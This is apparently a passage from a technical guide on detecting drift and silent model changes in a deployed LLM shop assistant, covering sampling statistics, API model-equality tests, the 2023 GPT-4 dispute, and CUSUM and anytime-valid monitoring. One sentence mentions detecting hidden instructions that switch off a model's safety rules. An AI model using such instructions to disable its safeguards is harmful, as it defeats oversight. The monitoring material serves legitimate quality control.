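A language model can answer the same question differently each time. The formula already allows for this in live traffic, where each conversation is a single try. A team that replays stored questions can easily overlook it, because the questions are identical both times and any difference seems to come from the system. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, ran the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, and 2.8% of its answers differed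 between the runs. For the June version, 7% differed. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed, well beyond this random variation. A difference of only 6% might have occurred even if the versions were identical.

Asking each question several times averages out some of the randomness, but the repeated answers do not count as separate evidence about how the assistant handles questions in general. The same is true of several conversations with one customer, who may ask about the same lost parcel each time. Statisticians allow for such clusters with the design effect:

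design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of observations in each cluster. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar outcomes within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters, and 1 if they are always the same. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. If the shop asks 200 questions five times each and *ρ* is 0.7, the design effect is 3.8, and the 1,000 answers contain about as much information as single answers to 263 different questions.

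When clusters differ in size, *m* is the sum of their squared sizes divided by the total number of observations, so one large cluster can raise it considerably. Suppose 100 of the 3,800 conversations in each month come from one reseller, and everyone else appears once. Then *m* is 3.6, and if *ρ* is 0.2, the design effect is about 1.5. The interval for the rise widens from 0.3–1.7 to 0.1–1.9 points. To regain 80% power, the shop would need about 5,800 labels per month.

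The baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from a sample. If the shop knew the healthy rate was exactly 2%, it could detect a rise to 3% with about 1,750 labels from June and none from May. Estimating both rates takes 3,800 labels from each month. A shop that plans many later comparisons can label a larger baseline sample once and fewer conversations each time afterwards. With 10,000 labels from May, each later period needs about 2,700. But all the comparisons then share any error in the baseline. If May's estimate is too low by chance, every later month will look worse than it is.

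Taking more labels from the same days doesn't reduce the error caused by day-to-day variation in the healthy rate. Suppose the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, perhaps because deliveries run late on some days. If the shop took all its May labels from one day and all its June labels from another, the margin would grow from 0.7 to about 1.1 points, and the interval for a one-point rise would include zero. If it spread the same labels over seven days in each month, the margin would be slightly under 0.8. Whole weeks are best because they also give each month the same mix of weekdays and weekends.

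### Comparing whole distributions

Many signals, such as message lengths, reply times and the mix of topics, are distributions rather than simple rates. Operators often reduce the difference between two distributions to one number.

The population stability index (PSI) is common in banking, where analysts use it to check whether new loan applicants still resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. The analyst sorts the data into bins, such as topics or ranges of length, and calculates:

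PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ is the share of the baseline in bin *i* and *a*ᵢ is the current share. The index is zero if all the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. In the sale described in the first section, refund questions went from 20% to 40% of conversations. With two bins, refunds and everything else, the PSI is 0.2 × ln(2) − 0.2 × ln(0.75), or about 0.20.

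By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The sale's PSI falls in between, although the sale raised the share of wrong answers from 2% to 3%. The PSI doesn't account for how often the assistant gets each topic wrong, so it would have been the same if delivery questions had risen from 20% to 40% by replacing other easy questions, which would have left the error rate unchanged.

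The rule of thumb also doesn't account for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (*B* − 1) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), where *B* is the number of bins and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes in the two periods. With ten bins and 100 conversations in each period, this is 0.18, so a stable system would often seem to have changed. With 10,000 in each period, it is 0.002. If a bin is empty, the logarithm is undefined or infinite, so analysts usually merge bins or add a small count to each.

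For a continuous quantity, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic avoids bins altogether:

*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

*F*₁(*x*) is the share of baseline values at or below *x*, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share for the current period. *D* is the largest gap between *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) at any value of *x*. If 50% of May's messages and 58% of June's contain 20 words or fewer, and the gap is smaller at every other length, *D* is 0.08.

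When both samples have *n* values, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(2/*n*). The threshold shrinks as the samples grow:

| Messages in each period | Smallest significant *D* |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 (one day) | 0.019 |
| 300,000 (one month) | 0.0035 |

Suppose the share of messages with 20 words or fewer rises from 50% to 50.5%. The shop would not detect this trivial change in a day's data, but in a month's data the same change gives a p-value of about 0.001. No two months of real traffic are exactly alike, so with enough data almost every comparison becomes significant. The p-value concerns only whether the difference is zero, so the shop should compare *D* itself with a limit it chose in advance. Clustering makes the problem worse because the test counts a reseller's 100 similar messages as 100 independent ones.

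*D* can also be small when a change matters a lot. If only the slowest replies get slower, and the share that arrive within ten seconds falls from 99% to 94%, *D* may be just 0.05, yet the shop has broken its own service standard. Where the standard sets a particular limit, a simpler check is to compare the share of replies beyond that limit with the baseline share.

### Sending the same prompts at two dates

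The shop can keep the inputs constant by sending the assistant the same test prompts in both months, so that a change in customers can't affect the result. The shop also has to freeze everything else the answers depend on. The correct answer to a prompt about a real order would change once the parcel arrived, so the test needs invented orders that stay the same.

Say there are 400 questions with known answers. The assistant gets 12 wrong in May and 24 wrong in June. Because the questions are the same, the shop can compare them one by one:

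| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| Right in May | 374 | 14 |
| Wrong in May | 2 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 16 questions whose result changed, because the others are uninformative. If the assistant were no worse, each of the 16 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur about 0.4% of the time. Treating the two months as unrelated samples of 400 questions would raise the p-value to 4%, because that method allows for the possibility that one sample contained harder questions.

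Comparing answers to individual questions can also reveal changes that the total score hides. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from the US medical licensing exam, its accuracy fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June. But 12.2% of its answers had changed, so the later version must have corrected some mistakes while making new ones. A company that relied on the model for one of the affected subjects could have seen a much larger drop in accuracy than the average.

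Fixed prompts supplement labels from live traffic but don't replace them, because the prompts cover only the problems their writers thought of. The 6% error rate in June applies only to those 400 questions, which may be harder or easier than what customers ask.

### Testing whether a rented model has changed

Some tests check only whether the language model is still the same, so nobody has to mark its answers. These tests are useful because many companies, like the shop, rent a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The supplier can change the model without telling its customers. It might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, or quantise it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save money.

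Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples of text. In their simulations they used 25 snippets of Wikipedia, asked for a continuation of each, and collected about ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and combined the counts into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

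distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from May match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from June, but a May answer and a June answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether 6 is large, the tester shuffles the "May" and "June" labels many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester reports a change.

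The test had a median power of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, though it was much weaker at detecting a model that used 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It had a better than even chance of detecting that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A customer without access to the weights can use earlier answers from the same API as the reference.

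*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports less encouraging results, with power below 20% for smaller models and usually close to 5%, which is no better than guessing. It also reports large distances between copies of the same model, apparently because suppliers run it with different software. A team should therefore measure the test's power on its own model, for instance by comparing two versions known to be different. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tool the agent chooses in each situation instead of the text it writes. The shop's tester would send the same request repeatedly and count how often the assistant looks up the order, issues a refund or calls a person.

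A tester who can run a genuine copy of the model gets more out of each request. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API once and to their own copy 100 times. The copy supplies a probability for every possible next token, so they can rank the tokens from most to least likely. They score each answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks, and note where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 prompts the positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test checks this by sorting the positions *r* and adding up their squared distances from an even spacing:

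*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

In most of their experiments, this test was more powerful than Gao's. It was good at detecting hidden instructions that switch off a model's safety rules and moderately good at detecting 4-bit quantisation, but it missed most 8-bit quantisation. *DiFR* (2025) points out that Gao's method needs only text from the two models, while the rank test needs the reference model's token probabilities. The shop could not use the rank test if its supplier keeps the model's weights private.

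### Cheaper tests with a single token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely first tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the supplier processes each request together with other people's. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests in each of the two periods being compared, then averages the absolute differences across tokens. A shuffling test like Gao's gives the p-value. Fine-tuning and similar changes usually affect all of a model's weights, so even a meaningless prompt can reveal them.

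The TinyChange benchmark measures how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. The strength of the change typically doubles from one version to the next, and the mildest fine-tuning is a single training step on one conversation. The benchmark was run on five models, and each method was scored by its AUC, which is the probability that an altered model gets a higher test score than an unaltered one and is 0.5 for guessing.

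Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of algebra exam questions and 0.670 for model equality testing. The intervals around the first two overlap, so the clearest advantage over the exam questions is the cost. The method did badly on LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. It also works only where the supplier returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, 23% of the endpoints that responded did so. (An endpoint is one model as offered by one supplier.)

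A second method avoids that restriction. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", which are prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero, so most prompts produce the same token every time. The reply to a border input still switches between the two tied tokens, and even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie.

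To find border inputs, they send many short prompts three times each and keep those that get more than one reply. They then sample each border input 50 times for the baseline. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each and compares the share of each reply with its share in the baseline. One prompt would not be enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same reply three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, it would repeat a single reply on every prompt only about once in 1,000 checks.

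On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while model equality testing with the temperature at zero reached 0.88 and cost $67. The team later searched 131 commercial endpoints for border inputs and found at least one on 78% of them. The method fails if the supplier hides the model's reasoning, because the tester then can't see the first token.

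In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use questions with a short list of possible replies, such as choosing a letter, number or colour, because models have characteristic preferences when they pick "at random". The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model. The tester then combines the five p-values so that the smallest have the most influence. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a combined value of 0.005. The experiments covered 16 current models, and the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for the four claimed models in the cost analysis. The experiments tested complete replacement of one model by another, which is easier to detect than a small update.

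| Method | Requests to the API for one test | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | Text only | Under $1 per test |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 answers of up to 30 tokens | The model's weights, to generate 10,000 local answers | Not stated in dollars |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 single tokens | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
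| Border inputs | 15 single tokens | Text only, and prompts with a tie | $2.20 a year for one test an hour |
| Finite-choice questions | 250 short answers | Text only, and a trusted source for the reference | $0.003 to $0.048 per test |

The costs are not directly comparable because they are based on different models and prices. The $0.14 also covers only one request an hour, so collecting a new sample of ten takes ten hours. At the same rate of one answer per prompt every hour, model equality testing costs $146 a year and the algebra questions cost $332.

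### A detected change may be harmless

All of these methods test whether the model's outputs have the same distribution as before. A positive result shows that something about the service has changed, but not that customers are getting worse answers.

Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's test detected with certainty a difference between one supplier's version of a Mistral model and the original. The supplier's software left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and made the texts seem completely different. Once they restored the space, the test detected a difference in only 21% of trials. In Chauvin's live monitoring, the names of one model's top tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the supplier made a superficial change in how it converts tokens to text.

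A difference can also come from the tester's or supplier's settings. Miao and colleagues found that even small configuration changes made their test detect a difference for some models, although the model was the same. If the shop edits the assistant's standing instructions between May and June and includes them in its test prompts, it may detect its own edit.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a flagged change really happened. Log-probability tracking followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The later border-input study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the supplier Together AI, which had begun redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different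 model. The other seven had no direct confirmation.

A very sensitive test is a good trigger for a closer look. If a two-dollar test detects a change, the shop can run its 400 questions again and have reviewers label a sample of live conversations. To focus the test on what matters, Gao and colleagues also describe measuring similarity by whether each answer passes an automatic check, so that the test detects only changes in the pass rate.

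Some harmful changes don't change the model. If the shop's refund policy in the assistant's documents goes out of date, the model's reply to "x" will be the same as before.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, its strongest model, had got worse since its release. Chen and colleagues seemed to confirm this, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The researchers had sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 did far worse in June at recognising prime numbers and producing code that ran.

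Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the result came largely from the choice of questions. The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, using 500 numbers that were all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers, and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could tell whether a number was prime.

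Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the test. On the combined set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51.1%. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on this fall is about four points, so chance can't explain it. The June version correctly classified 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites, so a test with only composites would have made it look almost perfect.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the model on harder composites than Chen and colleagues did. They left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that the model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about one in twenty composites in this range passes that filter. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, most of which are easy to spot, and the March version correctly identified numbers divisible by 2 or 5. It could therefore score well on the easier set even if it scored badly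 on the harder one.

Part of the fall came from a change in how the model responded to an instruction in the prompt to think step by step. In March it wrote out its reasoning, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it usually gave just a yes or no, and the average was four characters. Without that instruction, accuracy fell much less between March and June, from 59.6% to 51%. In their October slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) list sensitivity to the prompt as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, because a test's result may reflect the wording of its prompt instead of the model.

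The result for code has a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed the tests. But the study doesn't firmly establish that the code got better either, because it used only 50 problems. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +37 points for the 18-point improvement.

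Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) and its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They found no evidence that GPT-4's capabilities had declined, but accepted that its behaviour had changed. A comparison with one fixed prompt per task measures behaviour. To show a loss of capability, the researchers would have had to try many different prompts and still find the later version worse.

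Two dates are also too few to establish a trend. Chen and colleagues compared two named releases, so their results show how those releases differed on eight tasks. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2% on the same prime-number questions, and GPT-4 improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. James Zou, one of the three researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

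For developers building on GPT-4, the change in behaviour could be as disruptive as a loss of ability. A program that ran the model's code directly would have failed far more often in June, until its developer noticed the new formatting marks and stripped them out.

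## Repeated monitoring and the control of false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off, on average, once in every 20 uses on a healthy system. That may be acceptable for a single comparison of May with June. But if the shop runs the test every morning for 30 days, on new conversations each time, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If it tests 20 metrics every morning, it should expect about one false alarm a day.

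The alert rule from the first section, which triggers at 29 or more wrong answers in 1,000, has a false-alarm rate of only 3% a day. Over 30 healthy days, it has a more than 60% chance of going off at least once.

### Testing a running total

Suppose the shop adds each day's labels to a running total and tests the total every morning. Successive totals share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly than they would with separate samples. But the probability of at least one false alarm is still about 25% after 20 tests at the 5% level, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

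An ordinary confidence interval has the stated chance of containing the true rate at one sample size fixed in advance. The chance that it contains the true rate at every sample size as data arrive is much lower. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated yes-or-no outcomes and a standard lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked the bound once, it was wrong about that often. When they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 outcomes, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

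The same mistake affects monitors for language models. Li followed the common practice of testing a moving window of recent scores at the 5% level, and repeated the test after every new score. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67% in a second dataset. A sequential test designed for repeated looks raised one on 3%. The moving-window test seemed to detect real changes in the judge quickly, but in 16 of 60 runs its first alarm came before the change.

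### Readings that depend on each other

Many dashboards plot a seven-day average, which shares six of its seven days with the average from the day before. A single day that is high by chance therefore raises the average for a week. This overlap makes a false alarm somewhat less likely in any given month than it would be with independent readings, but the false alarms come on consecutive days and look like a lasting problem.

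Real conditions also vary from day to day. If the healthy rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points between days, as in the previous section, the rule of 29 in 1,000 gives a false alarm on 6% or 7% of healthy days instead of 3%. If the bad days come from late deliveries that last most of a week, the false alarms will also cluster. The shop should set its limits from the spread of daily rates over several healthy weeks, because the sampling formula alone gives limits that are too tight.

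### Confirming an alarm with new data

After an extreme reading, the next one tends to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. On healthy days that trigger the shop's alert, reviewers find an average of about 30 wrong answers in 1,000, and about 20 the following day. If the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions after every alert, the error count will usually fall the next day, even if the new instructions make no difference.

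Even when a problem is real, the reading that triggers an alarm tends to be higher than the true rate. If the true rate has risen to 2.5%, the average reading on alert days is a little over 3%, because only the higher readings pass the threshold.

Labeling fresh data after an alert reduces both problems. Suppose the shop labels another 1,000 conversations after each alert and acts only if at least 26 are wrong. It then acts by mistake on about one healthy day in 270 instead of one in 30. The chance of acting on a rise to 3% falls from 60% to 48%, but the shop will still almost certainly act on a rise to 4%. The shop should estimate the size of the rise from the second sample alone, because pooling the two samples would bring back part of the exaggeration.

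Sampling the new conversations from the same day shows whether the first sample was unusual by chance. Sampling them from the next day shows whether the problem has lasted, but a normal result can then mean either that the first sample was unusual by chance or that a real problem has stopped.

### Shewhart limits

Factories faced the problem of repeated checks long before software did. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs invented the control chart to separate a process's ordinary variation from variation with a specific cause. The chart plots each reading against a centre line set at the healthy average, with limits usually three standard deviations above and below it.

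Say the shop's reviewers label 500 conversations a day. The upper limit for the number of wrong answers is:

*np* + 3 × √[*np*(1 − *p*)] = 10 + 3 × 3.13 = 19.4

The shop gets an alarm on any day with 20 or more wrong answers. A healthy assistant reaches 20 on 0.31% of days, so the average time to a false alarm is 1 / 0.0031, or about 320 days. This figure is the average run length, the standard measure of how often a repeated monitor raises false alarms. The detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and the alarm. If the rate of wrong answers rises to 3%, each day has a 12% chance of reaching 20, and the average delay is about eight days.

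Shewhart's rule is applied to each day separately. It would detect a collapse in accuracy to 10% immediately, but five consecutive days with 17, 14, 16, 15 and 18 wrong answers would not trigger it, even though together they are strong evidence that the error rate has risen.

Engineers later added rules for patterns, such as an alarm after eight or nine readings in a row on the same side of the centre line. These rules catch smaller shifts but also cause more false alarms. For normally distributed readings, the three-standard-deviation limits alone have an average run length of 370 readings. A set of four rules that the manufacturer Western Electric published in 1956 reduces the average run length to about 92.

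### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carries evidence over from one reading to the next. The shop gives every labelled conversation a score that measures how much better a 3% failure rate explains it than a 2% rate:

- A wrong answer scores ln(0.03 / 0.02), or +0.405.
- An acceptable answer scores ln(0.97 / 0.98), or −0.0103.

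After each label, the shop updates the sum:

new sum = max(0, old sum) + score

On a typical healthy day, 10 wrong and 490 acceptable answers lower the sum by about 1.0, unless it is already near zero. At a 3% failure rate, 15 wrong and 485 acceptable answers raise it by 1.1. Because the sum restarts from zero whenever it becomes negative, a long healthy period does not leave a large negative total that would hide a later failure. The five days that did not trigger Shewhart's rule would add 1.9, 0.7, 1.5, 1.1 and 2.4, a total of 7.6.

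The shop still needs a threshold. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a simple one that guarantees a chosen average run length. If the shop wants an average of at least 100 days between false alarms and gets 500 labels a day, the run length is 50,000 labels and the threshold is ln(50,000), or about 10.8.

The proof starts by undoing the logarithm, so that the alarm goes off when the running quantity reaches 50,000. Shin and colleagues call such a quantity an e-detector if, on a healthy system, its average value at the time of the alarm is no greater than the average number of labels up to then. Its value at the alarm is at least 50,000, so the average number of labels up to the alarm must be at least 50,000.

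After a rise to 3%, the sum grows by 1.1 a day, so it takes roughly ten days to reach 10.8. The table shows the average number of days until an alarm for this threshold, two lower ones and Shewhart's rule, assuming independent conversations.

| Rule | Healthy at 2% | Healthy, but at 2.3% | Failing at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more wrong in a day | 320 | 75 | 8 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4.6 | 105 | 22 | 3.4 |
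| CUSUM, threshold 5.7 | 330 | 39 | 4.3 |
| CUSUM, threshold 10.8 | Over 50,000 | 345 | 9 |

A CUSUM with a threshold of 5.7 has about the same average run length as Shewhart's rule but takes about half as long to detect the rise. Shin and colleagues note that when both rates are known exactly, no other method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay.

The lower thresholds depend heavily on the healthy rate being exactly 2%. With 3,800 baseline labels, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points, so the rate could easily be 2.3%. At that rate, the 4.6 threshold would give a false alarm about every three weeks, while the guaranteed threshold of 10.8 would still average nearly a year between false alarms. The guaranteed threshold looks far too strict at a rate of exactly 2% because it then averages over a century between false alarms.

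The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a variant of CUSUM, has an average run length closer to the guaranteed minimum. It uses the quantity before the logarithm is taken and adds 1 to the old value at each step, whereas CUSUM takes the larger of the old value and 1. With the same threshold of 50,000, its average run length is only slightly over 100 days and its delay is about four days.

Reducing false alarms makes the shop's monitor slower to detect a real change. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the shortest possible delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the average run length before a false alarm, divided by the average evidence per observation after the change. For the shop, this evidence is 0.0022 per label, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10) / 0.0022, or about 1,040 labels, which is two more days of delay.

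The guarantee also holds when conversations aren't independent, provided the chance of a wrong answer in each one never exceeds 2%, regardless of what happened in earlier conversations. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends such guarantees to other cases, including a process that switches between two states with probabilities that depend on its current state.

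### Watching many metrics

If the shop tests 20 independent metrics each day at the 5% level, a healthy system has at least one false alarm on 64% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so the shop would test each metric at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% or less, even if the metrics are related. To keep it to 5% over a 30-day month, the shop would have to divide by 600, because it would run 20 tests on each of 30 days.

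The correction makes real problems harder to detect. With 1,000 labels, it raises the alert threshold from 29 wrong answers to 34, and the chance of detecting an error rate that has risen to 3% falls from 60% to 25% on any given day.

A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the average share of alarms that are false. The shop sorts its 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a limit of 1/20 of 5%, the second with 2/20 of 5%, and so on. It then reports every metric up to the last one at or below its limit. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.009 and the rest are above 0.05, the shop reports all four metrics, because their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. With Bonferroni, it would report only the first. The standard version assumes that the metrics are independent or tend to rise and fall together.

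The shop could avoid the problem by watching a single overall rate, but it might miss local failures. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline on one topic, whether it sent 10%, 20% or 30% of items to the stronger judge. A monitor with a separate test for each topic and quality score did detect it, even with a Bonferroni correction. A reasonable compromise is to page an engineer only for a few important metrics and keep the others for diagnosis.

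### A simulation of drift-detector false alarms

Most published tests of drift detectors focus more on how well they find a change than on how often they raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with Adult Income, a standard dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features such as age and education. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each setting five times.

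The simulation covered five detectors. The population stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, both from the previous section, compare one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC reaches 0.6, where random guessing would give 0.5. The table gives the average number of days out of 30 on which each detector raised a false alarm.

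| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Small samples inflate PSI, as the previous section showed. With 50 records a day and 14 features, at least one feature will almost certainly exceed 0.2. A team with small daily batches could combine several days of data or raise the threshold.

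A low false-alarm count is useful only if the test also detects real shifts. Singh also shifted the age feature gradually over ten days, by up to 20 years. For the largest shift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days in the drift period, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and adversarial validation on 46%. MMD missed every shift, so its low false-alarm count during the healthy month is not a reason to use it with these settings.

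Singh's simulation is weak evidence about what a Bonferroni correction does. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables give identical counts with and without it. The paper also gives the corrected level for 14 features as about 0.007, when 0.05 / 14 is about 0.0036. A single test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 of 30 healthy days, well above the 0.2 to 0.4 in the table for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. One possible explanation is that the software had already applied a correction in both versions. The PSI figures don't depend on the correction.

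### Tests that stay valid at every look

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, but it limits how often this happens. Another approach limits the probability of ever raising one, and it is easiest to understand as a betting game.

The shop starts with one unit of play money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 2%. It multiplies its money by 1.5 for every wrong answer and by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99, for every acceptable one. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1, so the shop can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that its money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 5%. If the shop raises an alarm only at 20 units, it can therefore check the total after every conversation and stop whenever it likes, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process.

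The e-process uses the same multipliers as CUSUM, without the logarithm, but it has no floor. After 30 healthy days the shop has lost nearly all its money. If the failure rate then rises to 3%, the shop takes about 29 days to reach 20 units, compared with about three days if it had started from one unit. More practical versions reduce this loss by betting less when recent bets have gone badly.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. These intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones. With 10,000 labels and a rate of 2%, an ordinary interval has a margin of about 0.27 percentage points, while a typical confidence sequence has one of at least 0.4.

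A team could instead keep an ordinary test and divide its 5% error rate among all future looks, for example by giving each look half as much as the one before. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this and found that the bounds stopped tightening even as more data arrived. Shrinking the shares more slowly worked better but still gave looser bounds than a betting method, even when they recalculated the ordinary bound only after every 25 outcomes.

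### Alarms for harmful changes only

A statistically certain change can be too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore raise an alarm only when:

lower bound on current risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance

Risk is the average loss, such as the share of wrong answers. The upper bound on baseline risk comes from a sample of fixed size, and the lower bound on risk in deployment comes from a confidence sequence that the monitor updates with each new label. If the upper bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and the lower bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how long monitoring lasts. This holds however the new data drifts, as long as its average risk stays within the tolerance.

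Say reviewers found 200 wrong answers in 10,000 conversations from May, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the error rate. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the alarm goes off when the lower bound on the new rate passes 2.8%. At 500 labels a day, a rise to 4% takes about five days to detect. A rise to 3% takes roughly four months because it is close to the limit, but would take about 11 days with no tolerance. The shop should choose the tolerance based on which rises it would act on.

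In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted versions, tolerating a rise in errors of up to ten points. The only distortion that consistently triggered an alarm was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, which people would probably find the easiest to read. A detector that measured how different the images looked might have been wrong about which distortions caused the most errors.

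The method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so after a long healthy period the average rises slowly when a failure starts. If the rate rises to 4% after 100 healthy days, the shop's alarm takes about three months instead of five days. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm then becomes an average run length of at least 1 / 0.05, or 20 steps. If the shop starts one test a day and wants an average run length of at least 100 days, it must run each test at 1%.

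### Adding a judge's verdicts

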